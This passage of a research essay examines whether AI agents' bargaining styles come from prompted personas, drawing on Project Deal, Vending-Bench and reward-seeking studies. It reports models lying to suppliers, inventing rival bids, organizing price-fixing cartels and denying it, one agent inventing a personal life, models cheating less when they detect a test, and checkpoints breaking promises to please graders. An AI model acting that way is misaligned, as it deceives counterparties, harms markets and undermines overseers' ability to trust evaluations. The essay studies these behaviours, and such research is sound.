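Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, but the single prompt changed them more. The three-step method worked less well with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

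With the single prompt, Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on general ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4 did not. The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues favor the three-step method because it changed behavior the least outside the target situation.

The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with statements typical of 22 personas. None of the methods changed the answers much. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, narrow training changes a model's whole character. The difference may arise because giving in to a threat after the usual reasoning is much weaker evidence of what kind of person is speaking than secretly sabotaging someone's code. The 9-point change may still be a small case of the same generalization, since a character who yields to threats of money burning might be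 expected to dislike money burning in general. But the fine-tuned models in that test also received the single prompt, which had side effects of its own.

Training on the model's own responses worked better than training on responses from GPT-4, a stronger model. This may be because a model's own responses already fit its usual character, so the training has less to change besides how the model responds to surrogate threats.

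These results show that developers can shape a narrow bargaining disposition, but each test was a single choice between two options. No opponent changed its threats in response to the agent's behavior or tried to exploit the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring whether other agents can extract as much from the agent with surrogate threats as with ordinary ones.

### The untested link to negotiation

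No published experiment appears to have tracked persona activations during a negotiation or tested a character-trained model, such as those from Maiya and colleagues, on bargaining games. The evidence linking a model's character to how it bargains is therefore still indirect.

The closest work on activations is *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025), which steered Llama 3.1 8B while it haggled over goods from Craigslist. The steering vectors represented making counteroffers and politeness, which are parts of a bargaining style, not a whole persona. The researchers chose layers by contrasting replies to a proposed discount, such as "possible" and "impossible", so the method may partly have located a willingness to agree. The effect on politeness was about 20 times larger over several turns than in a single reply, which suggests that the effect of a small internal change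 can build up as a negotiation continues.

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, used questionnaires rather than activations to measure models' character before and after play. The models talked and then chose moves in three-player social dilemmas that lasted five rounds. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that fit a trait. In the mixed games, the model played with one player instructed to be benevolent and one instructed to be malicious.

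| Model | Agreeableness, identical players | Agreeableness, mixed players | Machiavellianism, identical players | Machiavellianism, mixed players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +14 | +25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +6 (not significant) | +36 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +4 | +3 | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The first two models seem to have picked up character from the game, while gpt-oss-120b kept these two traits almost unchanged. Repeating the system prompt before every turn made this worse, and Llama's agreeableness fell by 46 points. Chang and colleagues think the repetition fails because the prompt leaves out traits such as agreeableness. A simpler explanation is that the prompt begins "You are a competitive game player", so each repetition is further evidence of a competitive character. When the researchers added statements of the model's original traits,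 agreeableness fell by only 6 points. But a model's questionnaire answers may change without its play changing, just as Sun and Zhang's model could sound more forgiving while sending less money.

A direct test would add an internal measurement to the experiment proposed earlier, in which the prompt tells a seller only to open high. Researchers would record Llama 3.3 70B's position on the Assistant Axis at every turn and check whether it moved away from the Assistant in the runs where the model also began to invent rival offers. They could then cap the model's activations and see whether its position and its rate of lying returned to normal, using random directions of the same size as a control. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer with access to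 its own model's activations could run a similar test on the agents that people use.

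## Agents that trade for people or run simulated businesses

For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes the experiment, which is useful here because the goods were real and the participants chose their agents' instructions.

### A market among colleagues

Sixty-nine employees in the San Francisco office took part. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers went into their agent's system prompt. Everyone had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for purchases and sales. The market ran on Slack, where software called on the agents in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could intervene once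 trading began.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel with the same people. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, but participants learned this only after completing a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners then exchanged the goods in person, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

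Participants got better prices when Opus traded for them than when Haiku did. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. In one example, Opus opened by asking $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing bidders pushed the price up to $65, whereas Haiku opened at $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The participants hardly noticed such differences. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

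Instructions about how to negotiate seemed to matter much less. One participant wanted to be thought of as "nice and not a haggler", and another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude identify from the interviews the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining, about 41% of the total. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell. Those that sold went for roughly $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, and the advantage shrank to $0.95 after accounting for that. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which was also not significant.

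### How large an effect the market could have missed

Anthropic's footnotes give estimates and p-values but no confidence intervals, though readers can work out a rough interval from each pair. For aggressive buyers, the estimate is $0.56 and the p-value is 0.778. That puts the estimate about 0.28 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is about $2, and the 95% interval extends almost $4 on either side of the estimate.

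| Comparison | Estimate | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive instructions: chance of a sale | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Aggressive instructions: seller's price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Aggressive instructions: buyer's price | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: chance of a sale | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 points |
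| Opus instead of Haiku: seller's price | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: buyer's price | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

Telling an agent to buy aggressively might therefore have saved $3 an item, more than the estimated saving from having Opus. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size to have an 80% chance of being detected. That is around $5.60 for buyers, nearly half the median price, and 18 percentage points for the chance of a sale. The sellers' estimate looks more precise, but its scale is unclear because the footnote gives it in dollars while describing the outcome as a fraction of the gap between a seller's asking price and minimum.

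Anthropic's conclusion that model quality "mattered much more" than prompting is stronger than these figures support. The two effects on buyers' prices differ by about $3. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is about $2.20, so the difference isn't significant either. Anthropic also assigned the models at random but let participants choose their own instructions, and people who choose an aggressive agent may differ from others in what they own and what they want.

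This result is compatible with the large effects of persona prompts in laboratory studies. Those prompts spelled out tactics, whereas many of the instructions here were probably a line or two among lists of items and prices. Anthropic notes some tension between this result and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

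### The cowboy's accent and the cowboy's price

The agents could follow instructions about style well. A participant called Rowan asked for an agent that talked like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and its posts repeatedly described it tipping its dusty hat, wiping away tears and staring into the sunset. When it tried to buy a bicycle, another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike for about $75. The cowboy agent pleaded poverty and offered $55, the seller suggested $65, and the cowboy agent held its hat to its chest and accepted.

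Apart from the cowboy's way of talking, this negotiation consists of an offer of 75, a counteroffer of 55 and an agreement at the midpoint. An agent that talked like an accountant could have made the same moves. The clearest mistake came earlier, when the cowboy advertised that he had up to $100 to spend. A desperate character might well reveal this, but an ordinary Assistant might too, since the post-trained travelers in Kang and colleagues' study freely shared their preferences.

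The same person also bought the bike from the same seller in one of the mixed markets. This time Haiku represented the seller, and the price was $38. Rowan's instructions were the same in both markets, so the accent can't account for the $27 difference. These are only two deals, though, and some of the difference may be luck.

So researchers have to measure an agent's manner of speech separately from its bargaining outcome. Manner can still affect price by influencing the other party, as it seems to have done in the negotiation tournament, where warm agents lost fewer deals. A hard-luck story might win concessions from a sympathetic seller or lead a shrewd one to hold out. To find out, researchers would need to send Rowan's agent into the same market with and without the accent and compare only the offers, but Project Deal has no version of the agent without the accent.

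The cowboy's splitting the difference is only weak evidence for the dominant-persona account, even though it looks like the Assistant playing a part. Rowan asked only for a way of talking, and people don't usually expect a cowboy down on his luck to drive a hard bargain. A defender of the simulator account could say that he bargained in character.

Another exchange fits the simulator account better. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and the arrangements dragged on. One of the two agents eventually excused its silence by writing that "life got busy with moving into my new place" and mentioned a conversation-starting chair there, but it had invented both the home and the chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human interacting online instead of fully acting as an AI agent. People who arrange things through online classifieds apologize for slow replies by describing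 their week, and the agent continued the conversation as such a person would. Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a similar lapse by an earlier Claude that ran a real shop and promised to meet customers in a blazer.

Elsewhere in the same market, an agent whose owner had told it to buy itself a present bid $3 for the ping-pong balls and introduced itself as Claude. The seller's agent expressed delight at finding "a fellow Claude". The same model spoke as a person in one thread and as an AI in another, apparently because the contexts differed. This is evidence that the speaker's identity can change without anyone asking for it, but it doesn't yet show anything about bargaining, because the day with the dog was free and nobody haggled over it.

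### Told to maximize a bank balance

Project Deal was friendly, but Claude has behaved very differently in *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs gives the model $500 and tells it to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance, which is its score at the end of the year. The model finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, according to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*. In a multiplayer version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

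In this simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 lied and fixed prices, behavior that Marks and colleagues found hard to classify. According to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, it got 40% off by telling a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" when it was also buying from other suppliers. When the same supplier offered discounts, the model replied that other distributors were still quoting much lower prices. Inc. reports that Andon Labs considered those quotes entirely made up. In the Arena, the model recruited its three rivals into a cartel that raised the price of water to $3. Futurism reports that it also steered competitors toward expensive suppliers and denied this months later in simulated time.

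Andon Labs has since tested several newer models. Its findings for Claude come from *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). For Opus 5, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also reports the invented supplier bids.

| Model | Lied to suppliers | Fixed prices with rivals |
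|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Organized a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No instances found | In 4 of 12 runs of a separate simulation |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | In 9 of 12 runs of that simulation |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | In all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | Never, after considering it about 30 times |
| GPT-5.5 | No | Never accepted an invitation |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | No |
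| Grok 4.7 | Yes | No |

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. With 12 runs per model, a gap as large as the one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would arise by chance about one time in ten. The models also faced different rivals in the Arena, and whether a model could form a cartel depended partly on whether a rival would join.

The lies are well documented. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and sent the list to a new supplier as what its previous distributor had charged "for months". It calculated the false prices from the true ones, so the deception was deliberate. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid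 $1.00, a discount it had requested and failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price. Both lies were told to get lower prices, whereas the invented house move served no clear purpose.

Models could also make money without lying. GPT-6 Astra finished with the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs never saw it lie, while Opus 5.5 lied and averaged $9,235. In at least one Claude model, though, honesty coincided with weaker bargaining. Opus 4.8 had dropped its predecessors' deceptions, and it accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 obtained.

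### A persona, an order or a learned goal

Opus 4.6 may have been playing an unscrupulous businessperson, but a single character of this kind learned in pretraining doesn't explain how later models behaved. A prompt about beating rivals and maximizing a balance resembles the opening of many stories about such people, and Opus 4.6's lies, cartel and unpaid refunds are what such a character would do. In later models, these kinds of misconduct didn't always appear together. Opus 4.8 fixed prices without lying to suppliers, while Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers but turned down every cartel. Fable 5 fixed prices and lied to suppliers but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so.

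The models may also have been acting as the ordinary Assistant and following instructions. The prompt allows them to do whatever it takes, and according to the reference page *Andon Labs*, the Arena prompt for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a threat to shut down less profitable agents. Many models know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered withholding money from customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". Bluffing a simulated wholesaler could then be like bluffing at poker, which does not make an honest person dishonest.

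This explanation fits much of the behavior but fits some of Fable 5's reasoning poorly. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered it again in terms of "market stabilization" and "plausible deniability". A model that thought the game permitted bluffing would not need a cover story. Obedience also doesn't explain why models given the same order behaved so differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to collude, citing its integrity. In Anthropic's earlier *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real office shop under instructions to generate profits, and customers took advantage of it.

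Since the instructions stayed much the same, the differences between versions must come largely from training. Andon Labs suspects that the models' training environments rewarded such behavior and that the models find ways to rationalize it. It also speculates that Fable 5's limits seem to depend more on how easily someone could detect an offense than on how much harm it does. Similarly, when Opus 4.8 behaved well, its reasons were mostly about getting caught, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had talked about ethics. Opus 4.8 skipped one cartel as risky and "probably against the rules".

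If training did teach these models to pursue profit, they seem to do so in a fairly narrow range of situations. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, notes that Anthropic had described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models only days before news of its cartels spread. Both findings can be true if the model deceives mainly when its score depends on money. That pattern would fit either an Assistant that has learned to treat a business as a contest or a goal that lies outside the Assistant, so it doesn't settle the completeness dispute.

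A mixture of the last two explanations is the most plausible at present. The order to maximize profit brings out the behavior, and training determines how far each version of the model will go. Running the same shop under other orders would test this. If a model still invented quotes when its owner asked for honest dealing, or when its score depended on satisfied customers, following instructions could not explain the lies. If the lies stopped at once, there would be little need to suppose a hidden goal.

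### When the model knows the test

The newest models also recognize the simulation in detail. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper describing it, including the price sensitivity assigned to each product. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected the bankruptcy was staged. It placed small orders, haggled weakly and came twelfth. From the prices alone, this would look like a timid bargaining style, but much of it may have been a response to being tested.

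This awareness can push behavior in either direction. Fable 5 used it as an excuse to shortchange customers, but it seems to make Fable 5.2 more careful. The pseudonymous peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a programming environment that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's own audits of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 connected awareness of a test to an actual choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. How such models behave in a simulated shop is therefore a poor guide to how they would behave in a real one, and it isn't obvious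 in which they would behave worse.

### What real trade adds

Real trade reduces this problem because it looks less like a test. Unlike the bargaining games, Project Deal also had goods with real owners, competing bidders, and agents that first had to find someone who wanted, for example, a used folding bike. The agents chose how to open and how fast to proceed, so their exchanges show much more of a bargaining style than a single demand for a share of 100 does.

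Giving agents real money does not test their bargaining, however, if their businesses have no customers to bargain with. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real companies with $1,000 apiece. The rules forbade approaching strangers. All 15 companies lost money within 77 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

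Project Deal has gaps as evidence about the two accounts. One company made every agent, supplied every participant and analyzed the results. The participants were colleagues who would meet again at work, and some said they didn't want to look like hagglers. Claude was on both sides of every deal, so the comparisons would not reveal a habit that all Claude models share, such as settling at the midpoint. The experiment had other aims, so it never varied the context in a way that would favor one account over the other.

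Anthropic could partly test this with its existing data. Each of the 69 people had an agent with the same model and instructions in both all-Opus markets, so each agent bargained twice from the same starting point. Researchers could compare an agent's opening offers and concessions in the two markets, item by item, using only the prices. If a person's agent opened high in one market and low in the other, and kept bargaining that way throughout each, that would suggest that one prompt had produced two characters. If nearly all the agents conceded at the same pace in both markets, whatever their owners had asked for, a single Claude style would be the better explanation.

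## What the dispute means for research on preventing conflict between AI systems

Some researchers study how language models bargain because they worry about the much more capable systems that will bargain later. If AI agents come to negotiate for companies or governments, a failed bargain could end with one side carrying out a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity, works on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. For years its experiments focused on agents that deliberately cause suffering in a conflict. Such research is useful only if its findings also hold for later models, and the simulator account gives a reason to doubt that they will.

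### A skeptic's argument

A skeptic could put the doubt like this:

1. The bargaining disposition that an experiment measures belongs to whichever character the prompt evokes.
2. Later AI systems will enact different characters, or none.
3. Findings about one character are a poor guide to another.

Therefore, measuring or training bargaining dispositions today tells us little about how later systems will bargain.

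The claim that dispositions belong to prompted characters is about half right. A researcher who tested GPT-5.2 with only one layout of its persona would have called it a near-perfect cooperator or a habitual defector, depending on the layout. But the ranking of 11 models in price negotiations hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with real ones, so some of what they measured belonged to the models. How a context determines the character is also a property of the model version. Researchers therefore have good reason to distrust a number from a single prompt, but a profile built from many games and wordings can still be valid.

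The skeptic has a stronger case about later systems, since bargaining already shifts from one version of a model to the next. But Marks and colleagues point out that text about earlier chatbots enters the pretraining data of later ones, which may gradually build up a concept of an AI assistant that each generation reuses. They cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Bad behavior could therefore be passed on too, because the training data will include reports of Claude organizing cartels.

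The weakest premise is that findings about one character don't carry over to another. This is plausible for a cooperation rate, but much less so for a finding about how training produces spite, which could apply to characters that nobody has trained yet.

### From measuring dispositions to studying how they form

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, its earlier experiments mostly defined and measured properties that could make s-risks more likely, especially through conflict. The center still wants to measure these properties, but it now focuses on how they emerge and how developers could steer them. It also considers motives for causing suffering outside conflict, so it emphasizes spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

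The researchers can't examine the systems they worry about, and no single path to catastrophe looks especially likely, so they want lessons that would be useful in many scenarios. They chose personas because training a model on some of a persona's traits may bring out the rest, which would let researchers predict the model's behavior in situations the training never covered.

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several experiments that show this pattern. In the simplest, a researcher trained a model to associate a set of passwords with one another, then fine-tuned it to write some of them, and it began to write the others as well. Passwords have no natural connection, so the association must have come from the earlier training. The center also observes that personas usually come from pretraining data or similarly expensive training, and that it seems hard to introduce a new one robustly. If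 so, a developer who wants an unusually peaceful negotiator may need to start well before the final stages of training.

Another reason is that developers can't always train directly against the trait they fear. Suppose an agent rejects an offer of 10 out of 100 in the ultimatum game. It may be enforcing a norm of fairness, or it may enjoy leaving the proposer with nothing. A grader who sees only the rejection can't reward one motive and penalize the other. If spite tends to occur with traits that are easier to observe, such as cruelty in ordinary conversation, training against those traits might also reduce spite.

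The charity also argues that some misaligned systems would be worse than others. It would prefer a system that is indifferent to people over a malicious one, and a cooperative system over an uncooperative one. So this research could be worthwhile even if developers fail to align powerful AI in general.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has made a similar change. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) makes testing current models for scheming the second priority, behind studying how scheming arises, because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

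### What the persona agenda concedes

The Center on Long-Term Risk admits that its approach might fail, most seriously because optimization could determine a system's propensities regardless of its persona. A perfectly rational agent's behavior would follow from its goals, beliefs and decision theory, so its persona would make no difference. Less extreme systems could have the same problem if some propensities are so useful that enough training always produces them. For example, if a reputation for carrying out threats helps an agent in nearly every environment, training might produce agents that make threats whether they started out gentle or ruthless.

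Later personas might also be alien, with traits that don't go together as they do in people. A researcher who expected a spiteful agent to be cruel in conversation would then be looking for the wrong sign. Finally, "persona" may be the wrong concept, one that groups behaviors with no common cause. The charity considers this a minor worry for its main claims. That view seems to underrate the problem, because the bargaining experiments often failed to find the expected combinations of traits. Claude Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers but turned down every cartel, and a model steered toward forgiveness sounded kinder but sent less money.

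The charity calls the whole agenda "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's, but says it doesn't know what else researchers could study now that would be much more likely to apply to those systems.

One reply to the worry about optimization appears in a footnote, which credits the idea to Raymond Douglas. Even an agent that only maximizes something will have limited computing power, so it can't search through every way a negotiation might go. Its best move now also depends on what it expects itself to do later. It therefore needs strategies that it has worked out in advance and can reuse, termed "amortised strategy profiles" in the footnote. Personas might survive heavy training in this form. For example, a seller that always opens high, concedes slowly and never bluffs can plan around its own habits without working them out again for each buyer.

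This is a good reason to expect that later systems will have bargaining styles that researchers can measure, but a weaker reason to expect that developers will be able to choose those styles. Training would keep a stored strategy because it earns reward, so a constitution that prescribed a less rewarded strategy would work against the training.

### Cooperation for the wrong reasons

Even a repeatable result can mislead researchers who misunderstand its cause. Cecilia Tilli warns about this in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She argues that testing models on the prisoner's dilemma again is unlikely to help, partly because of the framing effects that Lorè and Heydari found and because the models' training data probably covers the classic games. She also argues that agents which are bad at pursuing goals may cooperate without strategic intention, which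 would give "false reassurance" to researchers who took it as evidence of safety.

Suppose that a model cooperates in the last round of a game because it hasn't noticed that the other player can no longer retaliate. A more capable successor with the same preferences would notice and defect. Affonso could not rule out that the Claude models that kept cooperating to the end did so because of this kind of poor reasoning.

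Tilli's description of models as not very strategic relies on work from 2024 and no longer fits the leading models. GPT-5.2 can usually find the equilibria of simple games, and several Claude models have run price-fixing schemes. Researchers can check smaller models for incompetence by first asking them which move has the higher payoff, then counting cooperation as a choice only when the model answered correctly.

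The risk that models will recognize a test has since grown. Tilli thinks it is especially serious for simulated dilemmas, which look nothing like the work agents normally do. Knowing it was in a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat far less often, so a peaceful result from such a model may show only how it behaves when it thinks researchers are watching.

Tilli proposes studying separate properties of agents instead of whole dilemmas. These include spite, coerciveness, keeping commitments even when it is disadvantageous, and being easy to exploit. Researchers would separately study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact and how much of it a given agent has. For example, one experiment found that agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

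This division answers part of the skeptic's argument. If spite makes negotiations fail, that is worth knowing whichever character is spiteful. The level of spite in today's models is much less informative, as Tilli and the skeptic agree. She expects current models' propensities to mostly reflect training to be helpful and harmless, and to reveal little about agents trained for other purposes. She also acknowledges that an agent may show a property in one group and not in another, and that a badly defined property could make past work obsolete.

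### Whether more reinforcement learning weakens personas

The bet on personas depends heavily on the effects of reinforcement learning. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that its claim that the Assistant is a recombination of existing personas is less likely to hold for training with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the model solved a task. Such training has expanded enormously. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining on balance. A model called Beam spent under four weeks in pretraining on 6,144 chips, then four weeks in reinforcement learning on about 10,500, using at least 1.7 times as much chip time. Much of the reinforcement learning time goes into generating attempts at tasks, so the network didn't necessarily change 1.7 times as much.

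Marks and colleagues are unsure how the growth of post-training will affect the persona theory. If post-training mostly brings out abilities that the base model already had, personas should remain a good guide to a model's behavior. The evidence they cite is mixed. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and in one comparison fewer than 1% of a post-trained model's internal features were new, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect personas to matter less if developers train models on work that no human-like character could do, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Their impression that the theory had held up through 2025 predates much of the recent growth in post-training.

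#### How rewards spread traits

The mathematics of selection suggests that reinforcement learning could first work through personas and later break them up. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, to track traits that spread although the reward never targeted them. If z measures a trait in each of the model's attempts and w is the weight that training gives the attempt, the change in the trait's average is:

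Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The first term represents selection. A trait spreads if the attempts that show it tend to get more reward, whether or not the trait is the reason. The second term represents changes in the trait as training passes it on, and is zero in the following example.

Suppose a model bargains hard in 20% of its practice negotiations, and training gives these 1.5 times the weight of the others because they earn more. The model makes spiteful remarks in 30% of the hard negotiations and 5% of the soft ones, so in 10% overall. The remarks have no effect on profit. After one round of training, 27% of the negotiations are hard and 11.8% contain spiteful remarks. After ten rounds, 94% are hard and 28% contain spiteful remarks. Training rewarded only profit, but the remarks became nearly three times as common because the model makes them more often when it bargains hard.

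Now suppose that spite lowers profits slightly, so that hard negotiations with spiteful remarks get a weight of 1.4 instead of 1.5. Their share of all hard negotiations falls from 30% to 18% after ten rounds and to about 1% after fifty. With enough training, profit determines which traits remain, and the original character no longer predicts them. If spite raised profits slightly, the same process would spread it through characters that had shown little of it at first. Real networks don't keep their traits in such fixed groups, but the example shows how personas could predict the effects of short training very well and those of long training poorly.

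*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) is an attempt to replace arguments like this one with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal account of the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on different reinforcement learning setups.

A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes a model more likely to learn to work out what earns reward and do that, because this strategy helps on every task, while a trick for one kind of task may be useless on the next. Even if a model is very unlikely to reason about reward at first, sufficiently diverse training can make such reasoning dominant. In the toy model, each tenfold drop in that initial probability multiplies the diversity required by about the same factor. Lambert puts current agent training at around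 a million environments, although many of those may be alike.

#### Keeping a promise when the grader prefers honesty

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this strategy in checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

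Researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on invented documents, such as news articles and papers. One copy's documents described graders who reward finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Each copy was then given a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers used documents instead of prompts because a model might disbelieve such a claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test.

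| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint mostly kept promises only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, whereas a character that valued promises would keep them whatever the grader preferred. A similar trend appeared in choices with no moral content, such as which of two equivalent coding styles to use. During training, the model generally became more sensitive to the grader's preferences, while its response to other authorities changed comparatively little.

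Asking a model about its character might not reveal this. The questionnaire answers of gpt-oss-120b barely changed in Chang and colleagues' social dilemmas. Yet even before it was trained to cheat on tests, the model shifted its coding style by 33 points toward the grader, and the training raised that shift to 86. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, reports a far smaller shift in a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5. Reading a model's reasoning helps only partly. In other tests, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%.

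These results don't show that reinforcement learning dissolved the model's persona. Someone who works out what the examiner wants is a familiar human character, and the model may have been playing one. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists an experiment in which researchers gave a model a reward-seeking persona, which then showed traits they had not trained. The checkpoints also hadn't had the safety training that might have strengthened a different character. Whether or not the persona survived, a bargaining style measured while an agent believes it is being graded might not last once it believes that nobody is scoring it or that the scoring has changed.

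Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as dependent on the situation. They suggest that a model might follow users' wishes in ordinary chat but think about graders in tasks that resemble its training. It might do either when negotiating. To find out which, researchers could give one copy of a selling agent documents in which graders reward profit and owners want fair dealing, give another copy the reverse, and compare how often each invents a rival bid. Newer models may be harder to test this way. GPT-5.5 recognized the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

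Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a good character. OpenAI found that training on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. So the amount of reinforcement learning probably matters less than what it rewards. Rewarding an agent only for the profit it makes in bargaining does little to preserve whatever mildness its developers gave it. That mildness might last longer if the rewards also depended on honest dealing.

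The Center on Long-Term Risk's second agenda, on safe Pareto improvements, depends less on how the dispute is resolved. These are changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave every party better off whatever strategies they started with. Surrogate goals are meant to be one such change. An agent with a surrogate goal doesn't need to be gentle or generous, but its response to harmless threats would still have to persist through further training.
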